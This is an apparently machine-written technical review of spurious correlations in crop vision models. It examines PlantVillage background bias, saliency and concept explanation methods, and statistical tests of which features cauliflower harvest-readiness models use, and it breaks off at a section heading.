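# Spurious Correlations in Vision Models for Crop Monitoring and Assessment

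## How crop images come to carry misleading cues

A crop vision model takes a picture of a plant or field, from a phone, tractor camera or drone, and makes a judgement that a grower would otherwise make by eye. It might name the disease on a leaf, tell weeds from crop so that a sprayer can spare the crop, count wheat heads to help estimate yield, or judge whether a vegetable is ready to cut. Many of these models score very well on held-out test images, but some of those scores depend on cues that have nothing to do with the plant. For example, if the photographer shot every diseased leaf on an overcast morning, dull light predicts disease in that collection. A model that has learned only this cue will score well on test images from the same collection but fail on leaves photographed in sunlight.

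The tasks vary considerably in difficulty. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, gathered eight public image collections, seven of them agricultural. Two of these have only two classes, as when a sprayer must decide whether a plant is a weed, while another has 27 leaf conditions. Ripeness can be even harder to judge because the relevant part of the plant may be hidden. Leaves cover the head of a cauliflower, so workers feel its size by hand. Kierdorf and Roscher (2023), in *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*, trained a model to decide from a colour picture of a single plant whether it would be ready to harvest within three days, which is what "harvest-readiness" means in the cauliflower studies.

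### How the models learn, with PlantVillage as the example

Most of these models are convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous one. Early filters typically respond to edges and colours, later ones to textures and shapes, and the last layer produces one score per class. During training, the software feeds the network a labelled image, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts the millions of numbers in the filters to reduce the error, repeating this over the whole training set many times. The researchers then test the network on images they kept aside and report its accuracy, the share of those images it classifies correctly.

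The best-known training material for plant disease is PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,305 pictures of single leaves in 38 classes. Each class is a pair of crop and condition, such as potato with late blight or healthy potato. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, describes the procedure: the collectors removed leaves from plants of 14 species, placed them against a plain grey or black background, and photographed them outdoors with one digital camera, on sunny or cloudy days. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, who count 54,306 images, trained networks on up to 80% of them and reached 99.35% accuracy on the remainder. Noyan lists three later results between 98.9% and 99.75%, two of them on enlarged versions of the collection. Guessing at random among 38 classes would give 2.6%. (Versions differ,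 and the one that Dalal and colleagues used has 15 classes, so figures from different papers do not always compare.)

Training gives the network images and labels but does not specify which part of each image should matter. The network can learn any pattern that lowers its error, so it is worrying that Noyan reached 49.0% accuracy using eight background pixels per image.

### What makes a correlation spurious

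A *spurious correlation* is a link between an image cue and the label that holds in the collected data but does not come from the trait the model should judge. For example, *Meta-Album* (2023), a compilation of image datasets, reports that all PlantVillage classes have a grey background except corn common rust, which has a black one. A black background is therefore correlated with rust in this dataset, even though the disease does not affect the background.

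*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation between the label and an input feature as spurious if the feature is outside the set someone has decided is relevant to the task. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious under this definition. The paper distinguishes two origins. Some spurious correlations exist in the world before anyone takes a picture. For example, a blight that thrives in wet weather will tend to appear under grey skies in any fair sample. Others arise from the sampling, like the black background behind the rust.

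A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. For example, a network has learned a shortcut if it labels an image "rust" whenever the edge of the picture is black. Shortcuts and spurious correlations are distinct because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model hardly uses.

A *confounder* is a factor that influences both a cue and the label, or the prediction, and so makes them correlate. For example, a warm, sunny week in a cauliflower field brightens the pictures and also makes the heads grow. The bright pictures will therefore contain more plants that are ready to harvest, even though the brightness of a picture has no effect on the plant.

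*Background bias* is a link between the label and the scene around the plant. For example, the pictures of a crop might show tilled soil while the pictures of a weed show a grass verge. *Capture bias* is a link between the label and how someone took the picture. Noyan traces it to the device, the collector's preferences and the illumination. If one technician photographs sick plants with an old phone and another photographs healthy plants with a new one, the two sets of pictures will differ in sharpness. Cutting out the background doesn't remove this difference, because it affects the leaf as well as the soil.

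### Why a good test score does not rule out a shortcut

Researchers usually draw the test images at random from the same collection as the training images. In this *in-distribution test*, any accidental correlation between a cue and a label in the training images appears in the test images too. If a rule based on lesions and one based on background colour give different answers for only 2% of the collection, their accuracies on a random sample of it can differ by about two percentage points at most, so a score of 98% could come from either rule.

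*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how a network can learn a misleading cue, using drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A simple network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, where classifying by position or by shape would produce the same score. When the researchers changed the positions, its performance fell to chance because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like.

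Separating two such rules requires breaking the link between cue and label. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, did this with a planted cue. They added a white square of four by four pixels to standard sets of small images (digits, clothing and everyday objects) and made its position depend on the class. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test images contained the square and much lower when they did not. It fell least for convolutional networks and most for vision transformers, a newer design that compares all parts of an image with one another. A planted square is a cleaner cue than anything in a field, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but gives little indication of how large it would be on a farm.

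### Why farm data breed such cues

Photographing crops is slow and depends on the weather and on which crops are diseased at the time. When a disease breaks out in one greenhouse, a photographer takes hundreds of pictures of it there and few of anything else. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, measured this effect in two Korean collections, using "session" for one farm or greenhouse on one day. The first collection covers subtropical crops at 24 farms. Kang gave a standard statistical classifier only the date and time of each image's sensor reading, without the pixels or sensor values. Averaged over seven crops, it named the right class 67.7% of the time, compared with a *majority-class baseline* (the accuracy from always giving the most frequent class) of 35.9%.

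The second collection holds 5,767 images of greenhouse crops in 25 classes. Photographers recorded each of four classes on a single date. When several images shared one series of sensor readings, they all had the same disease label in 98.4% of cases. Kang's classifiers used no images, so these results show that the session predicts the disease, but not whether an image model exploits that link. An image model could do so because images from one session share their light and surroundings. Splitting the data randomly does not remove these shared cues. In the first collection, 99.3% of the test images in such a split had exactly the same sensor readings as some training image.

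Crop growth can also create misleading cues, because the plant, the date and the weather change together. Kierdorf and Roscher used images of one cauliflower field taken on four dates between 23 August and 3 September 2021, with 541 training images before they added flipped and rotated copies. A model could use anything that changed over those twelve days, from the angle of the sun to the spread of the leaves, as a substitute for head size. Researchers have tested harvest-readiness models for reliance on date and brightness. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Cauliflower seems prone to this problem because leaves cover the head, making it a very noisy feature.

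Light varies even within a day. For *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (2023), the photographers recorded sky and soil conditions for each image, and the paper notes that the sky affects brightness, colour temperature and shadows. *Autoencoder based approach for the mitigation of spurious correlations* (2024) describes a wheat-head detector that confused bright, sunlit patches with wheat heads. The paper's title calls this a spurious correlation, but it may be closer to a look-alike error, because the patches resemble wheat heads and would confuse a detector even in a dataset where sunshine and wheat heads were unrelated.

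Images of neighbouring plants cause a less obvious problem. The plants share soil, variety and sowing date, and are usually photographed on the same flight or walk, so two pictures from one plot can be nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can score well on the second by remembering the first. *Monitoring crop phenology with street-level imagery using computer vision* (2021) reduced this effect by taking one image per parcel in turn until each class had 400. Mohanty and colleagues faced an extreme form of the problem, with several photographs of the same leaf from different angles. They kept all photographs of a leaf in the same set when they had a record of which images belonged together, as they did for 41,112 of the 54,306 images. Even a complete record would not have prevented images taken on the same day or in the same lighting from appearing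 in both sets.

Annotation can also introduce misleading cues. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) lists inconsistent annotation among the weaknesses of existing datasets. If one annotator draws tight boxes around fruit and another draws loose ones, and each labels a different field, then the field's appearance predicts how tight the boxes are. Researchers have examined annotation style in grape images for this reason.

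| Type of cue | How it becomes linked to the label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date and light | A class is common on one day or under one sky | Four disease classes with a single photo date each (Kang) |
| Background | Collectors use another surface, or a plant favours one setting | Corn rust on black, all else on grey (*Meta-Album*) |
| Camera | Different devices or settings for different classes | Sick plants on an old phone, healthy ones on a new phone |
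| Location | A disease occurs mainly at one farm | Soil colour or greenhouse fittings that give away the farm |
| Co-occurring plants | A weed grows among one crop, or crops stand in regular rows | Repeated crop arrangements in a crop-and-weed set (Dalal and colleagues) |
| Annotation style | Different people label different fields | Tight boxes in one vineyard, loose ones in the next |

### Irrelevant cues, proxies and informative context

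The word "spurious" covers cues that a grower would want to treat differently from one another. Blur, for example, is irrelevant because leaf disease does not put a camera out of focus. If blur is associated with a class, the association comes from how the images were collected and may disappear with a different phone.

Within one field and one season, the date is a fair proxy for ripeness, because cauliflower heads grow as the weeks pass. But *GrowliFlower* (2022), which introduced the cauliflower images, stresses that growth depends heavily on the climate, and that fields planted one after another can need harvesting at the same time. A rule based on the date, or on anything in the picture that tracks the date, will therefore misjudge ripeness in a cold summer. Even in a good year, such a rule cannot identify which of two neighbouring plants a worker should cut, which is the decision the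 model is meant to support.

Soil moisture can be informative about plant disease. Hilal and colleagues list it with temperature, humidity and leaf wetness among the conditions that drive disease, and they want future systems to combine such measurements with images. A plant pathologist who sees an ambiguous spot on a leaf over waterlogged soil is right to suspect a disease that needs wet soil. Whether a model should also use wet soil as evidence depends on its task. If the model forecasts disease risk, wet soil belongs in the relevant set R. If it must decide whether a leaf has lesions now, reporting disease on a clean leaf because the ground is wet is an error.

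A single measurement can also contain both useful and misleading context. Kang compared classifiers that received only soil chemistry (acidity, nutrients and electrical conductivity) with the majority-class baseline. The classifiers beat the baseline by 25.1 percentage points across pooled sessions, but by only 4.5 points within single sessions, where farm and day did not vary. Most of the apparent agronomic signal therefore came from differences between farms and days. The remainder may contain some real information about the plant's surroundings, but the comparison does not show whether it does.

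### From a cue in the data to an error in the field

Much confusion about crop models comes from failing to separate whether a cue is in the data from whether a particular model uses it. Kang's work on dates and Noyan's work on background pixels answer the first question, and neither requires the disease model that a grower would use. The second question requires the model itself. Researchers can map the image regions that affect its output, test whether that output depends on a named property such as head diameter, or change the training images and see how its predictions change.

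Knowing which cue a model uses is not enough to tell whether it will make errors in the field. A model that relies on the date may do no harm as long as it is used in the season that produced its training images. Another may use exactly the right part of the leaf and still fail on a variety that was absent from its training images. Testing for such errors requires images from fields, seasons and cameras that were not used in training, or records of what happened when growers relied on the model.

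## What saliency maps and concept explanations show about crop classifiers

Researchers who suspect that a crop model has learned a shortcut usually begin with a *saliency map*, a heat map showing which regions of an image most affected the model's output, according to one method. The model seems to be working as intended if the map highlights the lesion on a diseased leaf, but it may have learned a shortcut if the map highlights the table beneath the leaf. Researchers have drawn these maps for cauliflower, soybean and PlantVillage leaves and found plausible reasons to suspect shortcuts in all three cases, but confirming those suspicions has been much harder.

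### How Grad-CAM, occlusion mapping and LIME produce a map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the inner workings of the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps. Each one has high values wherever a particular filter found its pattern. The user chooses a class, and the software calculates how much the score for that class would change if each value in a feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The average gradient over a feature map A is its weight α, which is positive if the pattern counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

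map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ)

For example, suppose one filter responds to dense leaves and has weight 2 for the class "ready", while another responds to bare soil and has weight −1. A grid cell where the two filters have values 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell where they have values 0 and 4 gets −4, which is set to 0, so the cell stays blank. A Grad-CAM map is therefore specific to one chosen class and hides any evidence against it. The map is also blurry because the software enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the picture. ResNet18, the 18-layer network in the cauliflower work, has only one cell in its last grid for every 32 by 32 pixels.

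Occlusion mapping needs no access to the inside of the network. The software covers a small square of the picture, runs the network again and records the change in the score. It then moves the square and repeats this across the whole picture. If the score for "ready" falls from 0.80 to 0.55 when the square hides a spot, that spot gets a value of 0.25. If the score rises, the spot was evidence for the other class, and the map shows this in a different colour. Kierdorf and Roscher used a square 11 pixels wide and moved it two pixels at a time. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, that means running the network on about 15,000 altered copies.

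LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the picture into larger pieces called superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It makes many copies of the picture, hides a different selection of superpixels in each, and records the network's scores. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's weight in this formula is its importance. The formula only approximates the network's behaviour around that one picture, and the result is hard to read if the superpixels do not match real parts of the plant.

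### Maps of cauliflower plants with hidden heads

Kierdorf and Roscher applied all three methods to their harvest-readiness model. The images came from GrowliFlower, a collection of drone images taken of cauliflower plants as they grew. Each image is centred on one plant's stem, and the middle of the head, which is usually hidden, can be up to 20 cm away from it. The researchers excluded plants that had already been harvested, leaving 196 images for validation and 194 for testing. They expected a good model to rely on the centre of the image and ignore the background.

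Their ResNet18 classified 72.41% of the test images correctly. Its average class accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on ready and unready plants, was 73.08%. Labelling every test image "ready" would have been about 70% accurate if the test images had a similar mix of classes to the original training images. After the researchers added flipped and rotated copies, the training set had 3,792 images of ready plants and 2,432 of unready ones. They had made these copies 50% more often for the unready class, so about 70% of the original training images must have shown ready plants. Labelling every image "ready" would give an average class accuracy of only 50%, so the network had learned something, but it still made many errors.

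The three methods gave very different maps of this network. Grad-CAM highlighted compact regions, sometimes near the centre of the plant and sometimes at the edges or scattered. Many of the occlusion maps looked like noise, whatever the size of the occluding square. LIME's superpixels did not match meaningful parts of the plants, perhaps because neighbouring plants overlapped, and the researchers judged the method unsuitable.

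Kierdorf and Roscher then looked for patterns across the whole set of maps, an approach Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019 to find "Clever Hans" predictors, models that reach right answers for wrong reasons. They compressed each cauliflower map from 65,536 numbers to 50 while keeping 95% of the variation between maps. A clustering algorithm sorted the 196 validation maps into eight groups by similarity. They then assigned each test map to a group by finding the five validation maps most like it.

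The clusters did not correspond to ready and unready plants, but in one Grad-CAM cluster, cluster 5, about 95% of the validation predictions were wrong. These errors were split equally between ready plants classified as unready and the reverse. In the next worst cluster, 30% of the predictions (six images) were wrong, and in the others less than 20% were. When the researchers averaged the maps within each cluster, four of the eight averages were hot in the centre, above the hidden head, while the average for cluster 5 had no distinctive hot region. The clusters of occlusion maps did not separate good predictions from bad ones, since each had an error rate between 10% and 30% on the validation images.

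With only two classes, a prediction that is almost certainly wrong can be corrected by switching it to the other class. Kierdorf and Roscher did this for every prediction in any cluster that was more than 75% wrong on the validation images. Only cluster 5 met this condition. Accuracy on the test images rose from 72.41% to 88.14%. Kierdorf's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Image-based Harvest-readiness Prediction of Cauliflower* (2025), still presents the method as a way to inform farmers and improve predictions on unseen plants.

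### Whether the 88% would hold in a field

*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) refers to a base model and an adjusted model, but the adjusted model is the same network with an added rule that reverses its predictions in cluster 5. Its higher accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network learned to use better cues. The name "reliability score" is also misleading, because the score is the share of wrong predictions in a cluster. A farmer could easily misread a score of 0.95, which means that the prediction is very unreliable.

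The rise in validation accuracy from 76.32% to 90.31% was inevitable, because reversing a group of two-class predictions that are mostly wrong always improves accuracy on the images that defined the group. The test images are better evidence because they were not used to define the clusters or the 75% threshold, although they came from the same field on the same four dates.

An accuracy on 194 images must correspond to a whole number of correct answers, but the two reported base accuracies do not.

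| Image set | Images | Base accuracy | Correct images implied | Adjusted accuracy | Correct images implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 196 | 76.32% | 149.6 | 90.31% | 177.0 |
| Test | 194 | 72.41% | 140.5 | 88.14% | 171.0 |

Kierdorf and Roscher may have calculated the base figures on a slightly different set of images, or averaged them over batches of unequal size. Either would make the true gain a little different from the 15.73 points they report.

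The network made about 53 errors on the test images, and the researchers place 80% of these, or about 43, in cluster 5. Reversing the cluster's predictions should then have corrected 43 of them, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 30, so the reversal also spoiled a dozen or so correct predictions. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a little under 80% of the cluster's predictions were wrong on the test images, compared with 95% on the validation images.

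A more serious doubt is which class the researchers drew the Grad-CAM maps for. They write only that the method provides information about "the class of interest". Penzel and colleagues do not specify the class when they describe the model, and Roscher's lecture slides, *On the benefit of explainable machine learning*, explain Grad-CAM for an unspecified class c. Anyone could draw a map of the predicted class for a new plant, but drawing one of the true class requires already knowing the plant's class.

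If the maps were for the true class, a ready plant that the network classified as unready would have a faint or blank map, because the network detected little evidence for "ready" and Grad-CAM omits evidence against the class being mapped. A ready plant classified correctly would have a strong map. Clustering would then separate right predictions from wrong ones because the maps were made using the true labels. In a field, nobody knows the true class before checking the plant, so nobody could draw these maps, apply the correction or achieve the 88.14%.

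The published results fit this explanation well. Cluster 5 has no distinctive hot region, and it includes both ready plants classified as unready and unready plants classified as ready, as expected if it collected blank maps for the true class. The result is harder to explain if the maps were for the predicted class. With two classes, a network that finds nothing distinctive in a picture should be right about half the time. The cluster's 95% error rate would require evidence that nearly always favored the wrong class. Using one fixed class for every map would not explain the cluster either, since blank maps for "ready" would group all the plants classified as unready, including those classified correctly.

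Some evidence suggests that the maps were drawn for the predicted class. Kierdorf and Roscher present the method as one that works on unseen plants without human help, which would make sense only in that case. Occlusion maps for the true class should also have revealed which predictions were wrong, because hiding parts of the plant would tend to lower the score after a right prediction and raise it after a wrong one. Yet the occlusion clusters did not separate the errors, though those maps may have been too noisy to show the difference. Redrawing the Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class and clustering them again would settle the question. Until someone does this, 88.14% is not a safe estimate of what a grower would get.

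Roscher's slides describe a cluster in which nearly all the predictions are wrong as a "spurious correlation". A high error rate does not establish this, and the slides do not name a cue. A shortcut would usually produce correct answers on test images from the same field, so it would make more sense to look for a cluster of correct predictions whose maps have hot regions at the edge of the picture. Finding doubtful predictions is a different task and does not require maps. *Inductive Conformal Prediction for Harvest-Readiness Classification of Cauliflower Plants* (Farag, Kierdorf and Roscher, 2023) compares three map-free ways of measuring the uncertainty of a harvest-readiness prediction.

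### Right answers with the wrong hot spots

In *Usefulness of interpretability methods to explain deep learning based plant stress phenotyping*, Nagasubramanian, Singh and colleagues (2020) looked for shortcuts behind a soybean classifier's correct answers. They used 16,573 images of soybean leaflets that their team had taken under controlled conditions. The images showed healthy leaflets and eight kinds of stress, including bacterial and fungal diseases, herbicide injury and nutrient deficiencies. A 121-layer network classified 95.05% of the test images correctly. The researchers produced saliency maps with seven methods, mostly gradient-based, and a plant pathologist judged whether the highlighted pixels matched the symptoms an expert would use.

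Most of the maps for correctly classified images did match, especially for diseases with small, distinct spots. For iron deficiency, which yellows the whole leaflet, the hot region covered only part of the affected area or followed the edge of the leaf. The team then examined 90 random images, ten from each class, and concluded that the network had used spurious correlations in six of them. Five of these six showed frogeye leaf spot, so the rate was 50% for that disease and 7% overall, although ten images are too few to estimate the rate for one disease precisely. The researchers had also listed frogeye leaf spot among the diseases that the maps located well, so the network may have had more than one way to recognise it.

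The pathologist saw that the highlighted region in those six pictures did not match the visible symptoms. A spurious correlation also requires the highlighted feature to be associated with the disease in the dataset, and the study did not measure whether it was. The highlighted pixels might have shown an early symptom that experts overlook. Highlighting along the edge of the leaf might have been an artefact of the mapping methods, since gradient-based maps often respond to abrupt changes in colour.

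Good maps did not guarantee correct answers either. The network confused bacterial blight and bacterial pustule more often than any other pair, mislabeling up to 16% of the images of one as the other. Experts also find these diseases hard to tell apart. For some of the misclassified leaves, the hot regions of the map were exactly on the diseased tissue, so a grower who took a sensible map as a sign of a correct diagnosis would have been misled.

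Toda and Okura (2019) compared several mapping methods and gave a more favourable account of disease networks. Their main finding, as Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) summarise it in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, was that the networks captured the colours and textures of lesions specific to each disease. Toda and Okura also used the maps to find layers that contributed nothing to the diagnosis, and removed them without losing accuracy. This is good evidence that such networks use lesions, but it does not rule out other cues. Noyan's result with eight background pixels shows that at least one public collection offers such a cue.

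### Explaining a class through concepts

A hot region over a lesion in a saliency map does not show whether the network responded to the lesion's colour, texture or outline. Concept methods test how sensitive a network is to an idea such as "brown" or "blotchy". They also describe a whole class of images, whereas Grad-CAM, occlusion mapping and LIME explain one image at a time.

The basic method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects pictures that show a concept and pictures that do not, passes both sets through the network, and records the activations, which are the values inside a chosen layer. A linear classifier then finds a boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, v, points towards the concept. For an image x of a given class, the software calculates

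S(x) = (gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations) · v

which is positive if a small step towards the concept would raise the score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If 83 of 100 images of late blight have a positive value for "brown", the score is 0.83. To check that a score is not an accident, the user repeats the calculation with several random sets of pictures and applies a statistical test.

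Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2023), in *Concept Explainability for Plant Diseases Classification*, applied TCAV to two networks they had trained on PlantVillage's 18,160 tomato images. For late blight, the network with 92% accuracy had scores of up to 0.83 for brown and 0.64 for yellow, which matches how experts describe the disease. The other network, with 98% accuracy, had scores of 1.0 and 0.9 for red in two of its layers, which surprised the researchers. The red scores could be a sign of a shortcut, or they could be a side effect of the test, since the concept pictures were artificial patches of colour and brown contains a lot of red.

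TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thought to collect, so it is poorly suited to finding unsuspected cues. ACE (automated concept-based explanation) gets its concepts from the images. Amara and colleagues applied it to a network that had reached 95% test accuracy on all 38 PlantVillage classes. ACE cuts every image of a class into superpixels at three levels of detail, so that some pieces contain a single spot and others a large part of the leaf. It enlarges each piece to the size of a full image and passes it through the network. It then groups pieces that produce similar activations and discards the ones that fit poorly. Each remaining group is a concept, and ACE calculates a TCAV score for it. A person has to look at the groups and decide what they represent.

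Many of the high-scoring groups made botanical sense. For apple black rot, pieces with disease spots scored much higher than unaffected parts of the leaf. For healthy leaves, the groups contained different vein patterns, which botanists also use to identify plants. In the healthy blueberry class, the background scored low.

Other high-scoring groups consisted of background. The pieces for apple scab included a uniform, light purple backdrop, while those for spider mites on tomato included a darker, grey-brown one. Amara and colleagues suggest that the network may be using such differences to tell the classes apart. They also found groups of leaf shadows on the backdrop for black rot and for healthy tomato and blueberry leaves. They worry that the network could mistake dark shadows for dark lesions, which would be a look-alike error. If the photographer had shot one class in stronger sunlight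 than the others, the shadows would also be a capture bias.

For the classes that the network recognised least well, most of the highest-scoring concepts were background. The researchers conclude that the network had failed to learn the disease features and relied on the background, which hurt its performance. The evidence fits this explanation, but background might also have ranked highly just because the network had found no strong lesion pattern in those classes, and might have had little effect on the predictions.

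TCAV scores do not show whether a concept changes the diagnosis, because they count how often the sensitivity is positive and ignore its size. A score of 1.0 for a purple backdrop means that a small step towards "purple backdrop" would raise the apple scab score for every scab image, but the rise could be large enough to change the diagnosis or too small to matter. The researchers did not put scab leaves on another background to see whether the diagnosis changed. Together with Noyan's experiment, their study makes it likely that networks trained on PlantVillage use the backdrop to some extent, but the number of diagnoses that depend on it is unknown.

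### Why a map is weak proof of a shortcut

For the same cauliflower network, Grad-CAM produced compact hot regions, occlusion produced mostly noise, and LIME produced unreadable patches. We can't tell from the maps alone which one best describes what the network did. Kierdorf and Roscher preferred Grad-CAM partly because its maps were easier to interpret, but an easily interpreted map can still be inaccurate. Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Nagasubramanian and colleagues point out that two of their seven methods are mathematically equivalent for a common type of network, so a match between those two adds no evidence.

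Researchers have tried to measure the quality of saliency maps instead of judging them by eye. They can delete the pixels a map marks as most important and check that the network's score falls, or alter the image slightly and check that the map stays similar. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) examines ten such measures on remote-sensing images, including their reliability. Reliability matters because maps can change for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Penzel and colleagues cite Karimi and colleagues (2023), who varied networks' training settings and found that these strongly affected the explanations without acting through the predictions. The effect was greater for more accurate networks.

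Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the relevant information is. Every cauliflower picture has the plant in the middle, so the map would likely highlight the centre whether the network estimates the size of the hidden head or relies on the colour of the inner leaves or the way sunlight falls on them.

Some cues, such as the recording date or the dimming of every pixel under an overcast sky, have no particular location in an image. If a network relies on overall brightness, covering a square 11 pixels wide barely changes the cue, so an occlusion map will show little. Grad-CAM will still highlight some region, perhaps the bright leaves in the middle, and the result may look sensible. Penzel and colleagues later found with statistical tests that the cauliflower model's predictions depend on both date and brightness, which nobody could have learned from the maps.

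In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images with planted spurious cues. Explanations, including saliency maps and concept methods, were poor at exposing a cue when the user did not already know what to look for. They were worst at exposing cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a planted cue when it did not. The images were not of crops, but farm photographs also commonly differ in blur and lighting.

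False alarms of this kind are one reason not to treat a highlighted background as proof of a shortcut. Each cell in Grad-CAM's coarse grid also draws on a wide area of the picture, so highlighting from the edge of a leaf can spill onto the soil beside it. In occlusion mapping, the covering square makes the picture unlike anything in the training set, and that alone may change the score. The background may also contain legitimate information, as wet soil does for a model that forecasts disease risk. Showing that a network depends on a background requires changing the background while leaving the plant alone and checking whether the predictions change.

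Researchers who defend the maps accept much of this. Nagasubramanian and colleagues recommend them for "hypothesis generation", with scientists testing the resulting ideas by other means. These ideas can concern suspicious cues or real symptoms that pathologists have not yet noticed. This seems a reasonable role. Someone who has seen the purple backdrop among the concepts for apple scab knows to photograph scab leaves on other surfaces, and might never have thought of it otherwise. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) went further with sugar beet and retrained a network after explanations had pointed to the background. The approach works best for cues that a person can see and point to. For a cue such as the recording date, researchers need to start from the property itself and test whether the model's predictions vary with it.

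## Testing whether a harvest-readiness model uses a named feature

Penzel and colleagues listed eight properties of a cauliflower picture, including the recording date and the diameter of the hidden head. For each property, they tested whether the model's readiness score varied with it among plants with the same true label. The procedure needs only the property, the model's score and the label for each test image, so it works without access to the network's internals and can handle properties, such as the date, that have no location in the picture.

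### Holding the true label fixed

The test compares ready plants only with other ready plants, and unready plants only with other unready ones, to check whether scores rise with the date within each group. Across all plants, the average score will rise with the date even if the model does not use the date, because ready plants are more common late in the season and any model that is better than chance gives them higher scores.

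Let X be the property, Ŷ the model's prediction and Y the true label. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the test tries to reject, is

X ⊥⊥ Ŷ | Y

or "X is independent of Ŷ given Y". If it is true, then knowing the property of a plant whose label you already know does not help you guess its score. For example, suppose the scores of unready plants average 0.35 on every date, with the same spread, and those of ready plants average 0.70. The null hypothesis then holds for the date, although the overall average climbs as more plants become ready. If unready plants average 0.30 on 23 August and 0.45 on 30 August, it fails, and the researchers conclude that the model uses information contained in the date.

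Reimers, Runge and Denzler introduced this method in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*. To infer what the model uses from a statistical link, they rely on Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that if two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or some third quantity causes both. The prediction can't cause the property, because the network calculates the prediction afterwards. In their diagram of how a classifier works, the only third quantity that could cause both is the true label. So if a link remains after the label is held fixed, the property must be influencing the prediction.

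They checked this on pictures of a box or a cross with random noise added to each pixel. Seven small patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. Their network had a single filter and could learn only one pattern, which they could read from the filter. All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with the network's output (r², the share of variation explained, was between 0.978 and 1). When they held the label fixed, only the pattern that matched the filter was still linked to the output. For the other six, the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce a link that strong, ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

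The demonstration is convincing, but the conditions were favourable because the images within each class differed only in noise that the researchers had added to each pixel separately. In a cauliflower field, the plants within a class differ in growth, light and date, and these vary together.

### Three tests and a vote

A simple correlation would miss a curved relationship, such as a score that is high at medium brightness and low at both extremes. More flexible tests exist, but Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that none is reliable for every data distribution. Penzel and colleagues therefore used three tests that work in different ways.

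CMIknn estimates conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the property helps predict the score when the label is already known. It is zero only if the property and the score are independent given the label. The test estimates it from the distances between each plant and its nearest neighbours in the data, with the neighbourhood set to a tenth of the data, or about 19 of the 194 test images. It then shuffles the values among plants with similar labels and checks whether the link is stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data.

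cHSIC (the conditional Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) uses a measure of similarity between plants. Roughly speaking, it checks whether plants with similar values of the property also have similar scores, after accounting for the label. The researchers compared the result with 1,000 shuffled versions of the data and rejected independence if p was below 0.01. If only four of the 1,000 shuffled versions had shown a link as strong as the real one, p would be about 0.004 and the property would count as used.

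RCoT (the randomized conditional correlation test) passes the property, the score and the label through a small set of randomly chosen wave-shaped functions, so that curved relationships show up as ordinary correlations. It then subtracts what the label explains from the transformed property and score, and checks whether the remainders are still correlated. Penzel and colleagues calculated p by shuffling here too, because the faster method is less suitable for fewer than 500 images.

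They do not state how they combined the three verdicts in the cauliflower study, but they probably used a majority vote. They took the tests and most of the settings from *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, in which Penzel, Reimers and colleagues used a majority vote and a threshold of 0.01 for all three tests. That paper credits the idea of a majority vote to *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, a skin cancer paper by Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021).

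A vote among several tests protects against a mistake by one of them, but a later experiment shows that the tests can disagree badly. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained three networks to distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The last two clearly relied on fur colour, since their accuracy fell from over 92% to below 50% when the colours were swapped.

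The researchers then ran three conditional independence tests on 2,023 test pictures, replacing RCoT with partial correlation, which tests for straight-line relationships. CMIknn indicated that all three networks used both fur colour and background brightness. cHSIC indicated that none of them used either, so it missed fur colour even in the two networks trained to depend on it. Because these two tests disagreed in all six cases, partial correlation decided every result. The published cauliflower results include only the final verdicts, so we can't tell which were unanimous and which depended on a single test.

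### The eight properties and the results

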